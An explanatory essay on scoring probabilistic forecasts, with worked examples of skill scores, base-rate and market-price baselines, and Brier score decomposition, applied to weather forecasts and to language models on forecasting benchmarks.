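In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army's weather service, published an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day he had forecast whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains, and 96.6% of his forecasts were right. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that Gilbert's critique was one of those that appeared within six months.

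| | Tornado followed | No tornado followed |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley did know something about tornadoes, because they followed 28% of his warnings and occurred in only 1.8% of all cases. But he had to answer yes or no, and even when he warned of a tornado, "no" would have been right 72% of the time.

How good Finley's record looks depends on which forecast we compare it with. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, uses a forecaster who issues the same number of warnings at random. That forecaster would be right 94.7% of the time, and Finley made 36% fewer errors. Someone who always said "no" would have made 51 errors to Finley's 95, so Finley made 86% more. The random forecaster is a weak baseline because nobody would issue warnings that way, whereas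 anyone could have said "no" every day with no effort.

Finley might have beaten even the constant "no" if he had used probabilities. With 28% in place of "yes" and 0.9% in place of "no", his Brier score would have been 0.0153, against 0.0179 for someone who forecast the base rate of 1.8% every time. (This is generous to him, because it picks the two probabilities with hindsight.)

### Skill scores and their references

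Meteorologists express such comparisons as a skill score, the share of a reference forecast's error that a forecaster removes:

skill = 1 − *B* / *R*,

where *B* is the forecaster's Brier score and *R* is the reference's Brier score on the same questions. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one that only matches the reference has 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill. If "yes" counts as 100% and "no" as 0%, Finley's skill against always saying no is −0.86.

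The easiest reference is a constant 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Bastani and colleagues used it in October 2025, when they reported that superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over it, while GPT-4.5, then the best language model on ForecastBench, had achieved 60%. But beating 50% is easy when most questions resolve the same way. If one event in ten happens, someone who forecasts 10% every time achieves 64% of the possible improvement.

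The base rate is harder to beat, and for things that change slowly, persistence can be harder still. Persistence is the forecast that nothing will change, such as that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. One ForecastBench question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. A given world record seldom falls within a month, so a forecast of 98% will usually get a near-perfect score even if it uses no information about swimming. An evaluator can turn persistence into a probability by counting how often the current state has lasted for the length of time the question covers.

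When a question has an active prediction market, the market price is usually the hardest forecast to beat. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives an example from sport. A simple statistical model that used home advantage and the teams' win-loss records beat one that used only home advantage by 0.8 percentage points, and a prediction market beat the better model by another 0.4. The market's improvement is half as large as the gain from knowing which teams are playing and how good they are. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain, so nobody can get close to a perfect score.

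Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to skill scores partly because they measure progress towards knowing every outcome in advance, which is usually impossible. If every event in a test has a true chance of either 30% or 70%, a forecaster who always gives the true chance has a Brier skill score of only 0.16 against a constant forecast of 50%.

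Skill scores are also biased when there are few forecasts. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, two forecasters predict a quantity with random errors of the same typical size, so neither is really better. With *N* forecasts each, the average skill of one against the other is −2/(*N* − 2) instead of zero, or about −0.07 with 30 forecasts and −0.02 with 100. The bias comes from dividing by *R*. When the reference is lucky, *R* is small and *B*/*R* can become very large, but when the reference is unlucky, *B*/*R* can't fall below zero. Wheatcroft also found a bias in simulated Brier skill scores, and recommends reporting the difference between the two scores, which doesn't have this problem. The difference is better for a statistical test, though a skill score is still a useful description when there are hundreds of questions.

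### Skill that comes from mixing questions

A single base rate for the whole test is a poor reference if the questions differ in kind. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed this with an imaginary planet with two small islands, where weather forecasting is impossible and the best anyone can do is learn how often each temperature occurs on each island. They simulated 40,000 days of temperatures, drew forecasts at random from each island's own climate, and scored them on whether the temperature would be above zero. When they pooled the two islands, the forecasts had a positive skill score even though they contained no information about any particular day. The score grew as they made one island warmer and the other colder.

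The same thing can happen in a test of language models. Suppose half of the questions have a base rate of 10% and the other half 70%. A forecaster who knows only each question's base rate, and forecasts it, has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on the unlikely events and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on the likely ones, which averages 0.15. Forecasting the pooled base rate of 40% every time scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Relative to that pooled forecast, the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375, even though they know nothing else about any question.

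The pooled rate's score equals the average score of the separate rates plus the variance of those rates. In the example, both rates are 30 percentage points from their average, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the pooled rate scores 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24. The more the base rates differ, the more skill anyone who knows them appears to have when measured against the pooled rate.

A model that can sort questions into likely and unlikely kinds is better than one that can't. But a table of past frequencies can do this as well, and a buyer of forecasts presumably wants to know how much the model improves on the table. Pooling makes that improvement hard to see. Suppose another forecaster removes a tenth of the remaining error and scores 0.135. Against the pooled rate, the two forecasters have skills of 0.375 and 0.44, which look similar. Against the separate base rates, their skills are 0 and 0.10.

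Real weather forecasts show the effect too. Hamill and Juras calculated the equitable threat score, a skill measure for yes/no forecasts, for 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States. Pooling the whole country gave a score of 0.415. Dividing the map into six categories by how often more than 5 mm of rain fell in a day, then averaging the categories' scores, gave about 0.28.

The remedy is to use each group's own base rate as the reference for its questions. In the example, the reference then scores 0.15, and the forecaster who knows only the base rates has a skill of zero. Groups with uncertain outcomes still dominate the result because they contribute most of the error. An evaluator can instead calculate a skill score for each group and average the scores, weighted by number of questions, but one odd result in a small group can swing that average.

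One can also choose questions that have the same base rate everywhere, such as whether tomorrow will be warmer than the local median for the date. ForecastBench has similar questions about whether a country will have more riots in the coming month than its monthly average over the past year. However, a few violent months can raise that average well above the count in a typical month, so the base rate is probably below 50% and probably differs between countries.

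Hamill and Juras also recommend an easy check on any scoring procedure, which is to score the base-rate forecast like any other forecast and see whether its skill comes out as zero.

### Base rates for events that happen once

An evaluator with 25 winters of records can calculate a base rate for every point on a map. For a one-off event, the evaluator must first decide which past events are similar enough to count. Statisticians call this set of events a reference class, and often several are defensible.

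Suppose a question is whether a certain prime minister will leave office within six months. An evaluator might find that 10% of all prime ministers in parliamentary democracies leave in any six-month period. The figure might be 20% among those who lead minority governments, and 35%, based on a handful of cases, among those whose party has also just lost a regional election. (All three figures are invented.) Suppose also that a test contains 100 such questions, 20 of them resolve "yes", and a forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.14.

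| Base rate used as reference | Reference's Brier score | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.170 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.13 |
| 35% | 0.183 | 0.23 |

A developer who chooses the reference class after seeing the results can nearly double the system's apparent skill by picking a bad one. Evaluators should therefore choose the class before they see any forecasts or outcomes. They can also report skill against several classes, in which case they should rely on the lowest figure.

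Narrow reference classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases. A reasonable compromise is to start from the broad class's rate and move it toward the narrow class's rate, moving it further when the narrow class has more cases. Suppose the broad rate is 10%, and two of four closely similar prime ministers left within six months. If the evaluator counts the broad rate as ten imaginary cases, one of them a departure, the estimate is (2 + 1)/(4 + 10), or 21%. The choice of ten is a judgment, but a base rate can be scored like any other forecast, so the evaluator can try different numbers on older questions and keep the one that scores best.

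The share of "yes" answers in the test itself is an unfair reference because nobody could have known it beforehand. Hamill and Juras warn that in small samples it makes forecasters look worse than they are. With ten independent questions that each have a 30% chance of "yes", forecasting the observed share gets an expected Brier score of 0.189, which is better than the 0.21 expected from forecasting the true chance. If none of the ten events happens, the observed share is 0% and gets a perfect Brier score of 0, so the skill score can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero.

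### The market price as the reference

An evaluator who uses a market price as the baseline doesn't have to choose a reference class, because traders have already weighed the plausible classes along with the latest news. Each question also has its own price, so a forecaster can't show skill just by knowing that some kinds of questions resolve "yes" more often than others, as it can against a pooled base rate. The price is also available to everyone for free.

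Prices are not perfect probabilities, though. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas. In a market with few traders, a wrong price can also last a long time.

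The date on which the evaluator records the market price also matters. For 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus compared the price that ForecastBench shows forecasters, which is about ten days old by the due date, with the price on the due date itself. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, so ten days of news improved the market's score by about 0.008.

### Copying the price

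Forecasters who see the market price can score well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. At the time, it ranked above every other language model on market questions, including several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could do even better by looking up the current price.

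In July 2026 Good Judgment complained that the announcement of AI parity with superforecasters did not mention this problem. The following month Dominus, a pseudonymous author, tried to measure it in a post that seems to have appeared first on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone can check the figures, because the forecasts and the benchmark's scoring code are public and the post links to its analysis code. Dominus asked what score forecasters would get by simply submitting the price they were shown.

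The answer follows from the scoring rule. For each market question, ForecastBench takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the price on the due date. If *d* is the average of these differences and *C* is the price's average squared error over all market questions, the score on the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100, is

100 × (1 − √(*d* + *C*)).

On 11 August 2026, *C* was 0.0769. A forecaster who submitted the due-date price would have *d* = 0 and score 72.26. Sending back the older price from the prompt gives *d* = 0.0076 and a score of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line. (*C* changes as more questions resolve, so the line moves too.)

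| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The shown price, unchanged | 70.93 |
| The price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the copier line. The organisers run the benchmark's own models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, these models did little better than someone who always says 50%. They did much better when given the price but still fell short of the copier line, so on average their adjustments made the forecast worse than the price alone.

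It is harder to tell whether the top entries copy market prices. For one anonymous entry, "red-lizard", 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. But half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where an independent forecast would often be close to the market price anyway. An entry may also have looked up a live price instead of using the one in the prompt. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

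### Has anyone beaten the price?

Dominus then tested whether luck could explain the difference from the market for each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from each entry's questions, allowing repeats, and calculated how much the average difference varied between samples. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

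The correction is necessary because, in 527 tests, some entries will look good by luck. About 90 entries had results compatible with being exactly as good as the market. If all 90 were, about two should still appear to beat it, and two did. One was the superforecasters' median forecast, with a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100 on 57 questions. The other was Cassi AI's system, which beat the market by 0.022.

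The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, here to 5%. It uses each entry's *p*-value, the probability of doing at least this well against the market by luck alone. One sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 0.05 × *k*/527. Cassi had the smallest, 0.004, but needed one below 0.0001. If one leaves out the more than 400 entries that were plainly worse than the market and had no real chance of a lucky win, 90 remain and the threshold rises to about 0.0006, which Cassi still misses.

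Dominus justifies looking at these two results without the correction by noting that other people had publicly singled out both forecasters three weeks earlier. If only these two tests count, both results are significant (the superforecasters' *p*-value is 0.017). This reasoning works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high rank on the same leaderboard, based largely on the same questions. The test also treats questions as independent, which probably makes both results look more certain than they are.

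The tests compared each entry with the due-date price, which is about ten days newer than the price the entry was shown. The institute told Dominus that it scores against the newer price because entries on this leaderboard may use tools. This is a fair rule for a contest, but the tests don't establish the post's headline claim that 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown. An entry that copied the shown price on thousands of questions could well be among the 442.

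The institute does not appear to have published a reply. Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed every effect in the post, and objects mainly to how other people quote its rankings. The institute itself claimed that Cassi's accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (*p* = 0.41), which can be true whether or not either beats the market.

The *Financial Times* ran a separate test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system did about as well as the market, and it wrote in its reasoning for one meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, they stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. This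 is thin evidence, because the Federal Reserve normally decides on rates only eight times a year, and moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves that question's Brier score by only 0.006.

### What a forecast adds to the price

Someone who can already see the price may care less about whether a model beats it than about whether combining the two beats the price alone. A model that does much worse than the price can still improve on it when the two are combined. Suppose every event starts with a 50% chance, which one clue moves up or down by 30 points and another by 10. Traders know only the larger clue, so the price is always 80% or 20%. A model has only the smaller clue, so it forecasts 60% or 40%.

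| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.16 |
| Copy of the market price | 0.16 |
| Model | 0.24 |
| Price and model combined (90%, 70%, 30% or 10%) | 0.15 |

A leaderboard would place the copier far above the model, although only the model provides anything new.

Subtracting the market's score from everyone's score doesn't solve this. If all forecasters answer the same questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, includes a short proof of this. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, and all 130 model configurations did worse. The best of them, GPT-4o, scored 0.100 with the price in its prompt, and 13 of the next 14 were also given the price.

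Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, had already treated a model's value as what it adds to a combination that includes the market. Vaticinus measures this directly. It fits an equation that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then fits it again with the model's forecast included:

logit(chance of "yes") = *a* + *b* × logit(price) + *c* × logit(forecast),

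where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and the fitting procedure chooses *a*, *b* and *c*. The rise in the average log score is the information that the forecast adds, in units called nats. In the example with two clues it is 0.032 nats. A rise of 0.09 nats means that the probability of the actual outcome typically grows by a factor of about 1.09.

Adding any variable, even random numbers, improves the fit slightly by chance. With *N* questions, the average improvement is about 1/(2*N*), which is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus subtracts this amount from every result.

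Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, with 370,972 resolved forecasts, the models that ForecastBench's organisers run themselves added about 0.001 nats to the market price. Newer models did no better than older ones. In the only round with published human forecasts, 23 superforecasters added 0.09 nats on average. Vaticinus compared the superforecasters with the models on the same 56 questions and found an advantage of 0.087 nats for the superforecasters. The size of that advantage is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

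The result for the models is convincing but not very surprising. According to Bastani and colleagues, the organisers give these models basic prompts without access to news, so they could hardly know anything that traders did not. Outside teams' systems, several of which search the web, added 0.004 nats on average. That figure falls to almost zero without their best round, so it is at most weak evidence that research helps.

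The superforecasters' result probably overstates their insight. Vaticinus appears to compare them with the market price they saw, which was about ten days old by the due date, so they could also use later news. On the 56 questions, this price had a Brier score of 0.131, against 0.087 for the superforecasters' median forecast. Dominus uses the market price on the due date, which scored 0.100 on what seems to be nearly the same set of questions. Much of the superforecasters' advantage may therefore have come from news that also reached the market within days. They still did better than the newer price, but by 0.017 instead of 0.044.

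Added information is too noisy to be a good basis for ranking individual forecasters. When Vaticinus split each round's questions randomly in half and ranked the models on both halves, the two rankings by added information had an average correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The measure also ignores overconfidence, since the fitted equation corrects for it. If the model in the example gave 90% and 10% instead of 60% and 40%, it would add the same amount of information, but its uncorrected forecasts would be much more misleading, and their Brier score would rise from 0.24 to 0.33.

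Many questions that people want to ask a model have no market. For those, the most relevant scores come from tests in which the model can't see a market price. ForecastBench keeps a separate leaderboard for models without prices or tools, but its organisers told Dominus that they plan to retire it.

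## Separating calibration from the ability to tell cases apart

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Suppose half the events in a test have a true chance of 70% and the other half 30%. One forecaster can't tell the two groups apart and always says 50%. Another can tell them apart but exaggerates, saying 90% or 10%. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.25. Anyone with a record of the exaggerated forecasts could correct them by reading 90% as 70% and 10% as 30%, which would lower the expected score to 0.21. No such correction would help the forecaster who always says 50%, because those forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

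### Murphy's three terms

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the account of Finley's tornado forecasts, published a way to measure the two faults separately. It starts by grouping forecasts that gave the same probability. Group *k* contains *nₖ* forecasts of *fₖ*, and the event happened in a share *oₖ* of those cases. There are *N* forecasts in all, and the event happened in a share *ō* of them. Then

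Brier score = reliability term − resolution term + uncertainty term.

- The reliability term is (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*fₖ* − *oₖ*)², the average squared gap between what the forecaster said and how often the event happened. It is zero for perfect calibration.
- The resolution term is (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*oₖ* − *ō*)², the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is zero if events happen equally often in every group, and higher is better.
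- The uncertainty term is *ō*(1 − *ō*), the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the overall frequency. It depends only on the questions.

Take a test of 200 questions on which a forecaster used only two probabilities:

| Forecast | Questions | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| 40% | 50 | 21 | 42% |

The event happened 30 times in 200, or 15% of the time, so the terms are

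reliability: (150 × 0.04² + 50 × 0.02²)/200 = 0.0013

resolution: (150 × 0.09² + 50 × 0.27²)/200 = 0.0243

uncertainty: 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275

and the Brier score is 0.0013 − 0.0243 + 0.1275 = 0.1045. The skill score against the base rate is (0.0243 − 0.0013)/0.1275, or 0.18. A forecaster beats the base rate only if the resolution term is larger than the reliability term.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets each term more intuitively as a difference between two Brier scores. If the forecaster had said 6% instead of 10% and 42% instead of 40%, the score would have been 0.1032. The reliability term, 0.0013, is how much this correction lowers the score. The resolution term, 0.0243, is how much lower the corrected score is than the score from always forecasting the base rate. Evaluators can split other scores, such as the log score, in the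 same way.

The split also applies to comparisons with a market price. Everyone who answers the same questions has the same uncertainty term, so it drops out when one subtracts one Brier score from another. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, write a forecaster's advantage over the price as

(forecaster's resolution term − market's) + (market's reliability term − forecaster's).

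If the market is close to calibrated, its reliability term is near zero, so a forecaster can gain little on it through better calibration. To beat the market, the forecaster has to tell cases apart better than the traders do, by enough to offset its own miscalibration.

Most forecasters use many different probabilities, so evaluators usually sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and use each bin's average forecast as *fₖ*. The three terms then add up to slightly more or less than the Brier score because forecasts within a bin differ.

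### How luck looks like miscalibration

In the example, events that the forecaster put at 10% happened only 6% of the time, which could easily be luck. Even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and each of the 150 events really has a 10% chance, the observed frequency will miss 10% by some amount. The expected squared gap is *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*, or 0.09/150. The reliability term multiplies this by the group's size, which cancels the 150, so the group adds 0.09/200 on average, whatever its size. The 40% group adds 0.24/200. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore get a reliability term of 0.0017 on average, slightly worse than the 0.0013 in the example, so the example's result is no evidence of miscalibration.

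More bins make the problem worse because chance variation in each bin adds to the reliability term. If a calibrated forecaster's 200 forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, the expected reliability term is about 0.008. With twenty bins it is about 0.017. If each forecast has its own bin, every observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. The reliability term then equals the whole Brier score, and the resolution term equals the uncertainty term, as if the forecaster had separated the cases perfectly.

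Luck also inflates the resolution term. Sorting the 200 questions into ten equal groups at random would give a resolution term of about 0.006. The errors in the terms cancel when they are combined, so a small test can give a fair estimate of the Brier score even if its breakdown into terms is misleading.

Papers on language models often report a related figure, the expected calibration error, instead of the reliability term. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the usual way, sorting forecasts into ten bins of equal width and averaging the absolute gap between forecast and frequency in each bin, weighted by the bin's size. Like the reliability term, this error tends to be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. In the example it is 0.035, compared with roughly 0.029 for such a forecaster. With 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins,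 a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect about 0.07, which many readers would take for poor calibration.

Evaluators can subtract an estimate of the luck. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that no split can be free of bias, but propose one with less of it. It subtracts

(1/*N*) Σ *oₖ*(1 − *oₖ*) × *nₖ*/(*nₖ* − 1)

from both the reliability term and the resolution term, and then adds *ō*(1 − *ō*)/(*N* − 1) to both the resolution term and the uncertainty term. In the example the three terms become −0.0002, 0.0234 and 0.1281, which still add up to 0.1045 in Murphy's formula. A true reliability term can't be negative, so −0.0002 is best read as zero.

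The correction removes the effect of luck on average, but the result of any single test still depends partly on luck. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, derives formulas for the size of this remaining effect. In the example, they give standard errors of about 0.0014 for the reliability term and 0.010 for the resolution term, so the true resolution term could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.043. This forecaster can almost certainly tell cases apart to some degree, but 200 questions are too few to show whether it does so barely or very well.

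Siegert tested the formulas on simulated forecasts, using a forecaster who gives the true probability in five cases out of six. In the sixth, the true chance is 55% and the forecaster says 100%. This error raises the true reliability term to 0.034, above the resolution term of 0.029, so the forecaster does worse than one who always forecasts the base rate. Siegert simulated 100 tests of 250 forecasts each. The uncorrected reliability term was too high by 0.003 on average, but it typically varied by 0.012 from one test to the next. The correction reduced the average error to about 0.001 but did not change the variation. So for a badly calibrated forecaster, the correction matters less than having more questions.

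Meteorologists can collect large samples of resolved forecasts. Siegert also used ten years of daily forecasts for Dresden of whether the next day's maximum temperature would be more than 5 °C above the seasonal norm. With ten bins and about 3,650 forecasts, the corrected reliability term was 0.0004 (standard error 0.0005) and the resolution term was 0.054 (standard error 0.003). Even in a sample this large, the correction more than halved the reliability term, from 0.0009 to 0.0004. The standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because they assume that the days are independent and one warm day often follows another.

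### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting observed frequency on the vertical axis against forecast probability on the horizontal axis, with one point for each bin. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. According to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, points below the diagonal mean that the forecast probabilities were too high, and points above it mean that they were too low. The flatter the line through the points, the smaller the resolution term. A good diagram also shows how many forecasts each bin contains, because a bin with eight forecasts can lie far from the diagonal by chance.

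Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, add "consistency bars" that show how far luck could move each point. In outline, a computer draws random outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, so that an event with a forecast of 10% happens in 10% of the draws. It calculates each bin's frequency, repeats this many times, and draws a bar that covers, say, 95% of the results. In the example, the bar runs from about 5% to 15% for the forecasts of 10% and from 26% to 54% for the forecasts of 40%, so the observed frequencies of 6% and 42% are both inside. With only 50 questions, the second bar is so wide that if events forecast at 40% really happened 30% of the time, the point would still fall inside it in more than three tests out of four.

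Without such bars, readers can easily mistake noise for a pattern. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) includes a diagram of 178 resolved Polymarket contracts in ten bins. The 33 contracts priced between 20% and 30% had an average price of 25%, but only 12% of them resolved "yes". That gap is 1.7 standard errors, the largest of the ten. If all ten bins were calibrated, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in one of them more than half the time. Pooling the six bins up to 55% gives a fairer test. The prices implied 60 "yes" answers among 160 contracts and 50 occurred, a difference of less than two standard errors.

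The choice of bins can also change a reliability diagram. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins, and the three diagrams differ drastically. An analyst who tried all three could choose the one that made the forecasts look best calibrated. Putting the same number of forecasts in each bin doesn't reliably help, partly because many forecasts may share a value on the edge of a bin.

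They solve this by letting the data determine the bins, assuming that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as those with lower ones. The procedure sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and treats each as its own group. Wherever one group has a higher event frequency than the next, it merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall. Suppose forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% are followed by no, yes, no, yes and yes. The frequencies are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. They fall only from the second group to the third, so the procedure merges those two. The final frequencies, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, are the recalibrated forecasts, and the split follows as in Siegert's version. The original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.27 and the recalibrated ones 0.10, so the reliability term is 0.17.

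This gives everyone who uses the same data the same diagram, and the terms always add up exactly and are never negative. Luck can still affect the results, though. With five questions, a reliability term of 0.17 means very little, because the procedure fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes it scores them on. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to the diagram. A consistency band around the diagonal shows where the line could fall if the forecaster were calibrated, and a confidence band around the estimated line shows where the true one could be.

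They also split the scores of several forecasts for Niamey:

| Forecast | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution term | Uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Same model after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European centre's model is among the best in the world, but in this test it did worse than the base rate because it was poorly calibrated. Correcting it made it worse at telling wet days from dry ones, but improved the total score because the gain in calibration was much larger. The last two forecasts are almost equally well calibrated, so calibration alone would give a reader no reason to prefer either. The 0.026 difference between them comes almost entirely from the resolution term.

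### Calibrated but uninformative

Paleka and colleagues, building on a 2023 essay by Eigil Rischel, use an imaginary conclave to show how calibration can favour the less useful forecast. A test asks whether each of 100 cardinals will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Exactly one of the 100 is elected, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated despite knowing nothing about any of them. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95, and one of the front-runners wins.

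| | 1% for everyone | 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Resolution term | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The second forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won, twice the forecast, and nobody in the 0.5% group did. It still has the better Brier score, because it gains more from telling the cardinals apart than it loses on calibration. If someone in that group had won instead, its score would have been 0.0104, slightly worse than the other forecaster's.

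The apparent miscalibration comes partly from testing on a single election. At most one of the five front-runners can win, so the share who win is either 20% or 0%, and neither matches a forecast of 10%. If a front-runner won half the time over many conclaves, the second forecaster would be close to calibrated.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can also improve their calibration by giving dishonest forecasts on easy ones. Suppose a forecaster gave 100 events a 90% chance each, and only 80 happened. If the forecaster then gives 90% to another 100 events that are practically certain, and all of them happen, the total becomes 180 in 200. The forecaster is now perfectly calibrated at 90%, even though each new forecast is worse than an honest one of nearly 100%.

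Researchers make a similar mistake when they choose a method by its calibration alone. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that an earlier paper had ranked first for having the lowest calibration error. On a standard set of images in ten categories, the method cut the reliability term by 86%, but it more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 11%. On a set with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. A smoothed version of the merging procedure described above improved calibration without losing any discrimination.

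The opposite mistake is to look only at discrimination. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing. In the 200-question example the AUC is 0.76, and it would not change if the forecaster replaced 10% and 40% with 1% and 99%, because the order would be the same. The AUC shows how useful a forecaster could become after recalibration. Anyone who wants to act on the probabilities as they stand also needs the reliability term.

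### What the split shows about language models

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, drew 3,000 yes/no questions from more than 600,000 that had resolved on Polymarket since 2021. Six models received only the text of each question, with no search tool or market price. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, always forecasting the base rate (the share of "yes" answers) gave a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, or skill scores of about 0.11 to 0.15. The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.210, not significantly better than the base rate, and the smaller one scored 0.234, significantly worse.

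The researchers published a split only for "Opus". They tested two versions of Claude Opus and don't say which one this is, though the later score is closer to Opus 4.6's. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from end of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0.023 (0.016–0.034) | 0.012 (0.007–0.021) |
| Resolution term | 0.048 (0.040–0.061) | 0.034 (0.027–0.045) |
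| Uncertainty term | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The model's main weakness on the later questions was in separating likely events from unlikely ones. Perfect recalibration would have improved its score only from 0.193 to 0.181. The miscalibration was probably real, because with 1,500 questions and ten bins, chance would account for only about 0.001 of the reliability term. It cancelled about a third of the improvement the model gained by telling cases apart.

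The model's Brier score was better on the later questions because those questions were easier, as the lower uncertainty term shows. Its skill against the base rate fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10, as its calibration improved but its discrimination declined. We would expect discrimination to decline if the model remembered some of the earlier outcomes, and Li, Li and Cong suggest that the models give similar, hedged forecasts on events they have not seen. But the changes in calibration and discrimination are each only about two standard errors, and the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

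Leakage is a smaller worry for this split than for some of the study's other results. About 40% of the later questions resolved before Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated training cutoff, but only about 3% resolved before Opus 4.6's. Using a single base rate for all nine subject areas is a bigger problem, because pooling different kinds of questions inflates skill scores.

Li, Li and Cong also conclude that a question's subject matters far more than the choice of model. They made four comparisons among the Claude models, two between older and newer versions and two between Sonnet and Opus. None showed a significant improvement, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports. However, they don't report the uncertainty term for each subject. A score of 0.126 would show almost no skill if 15% of the weather questions resolved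 "yes", because forecasting that base rate every time would score 0.1275, but it would be an excellent result if half did. Some subjects also had few questions, such as geopolitics, where Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on only 34 questions.

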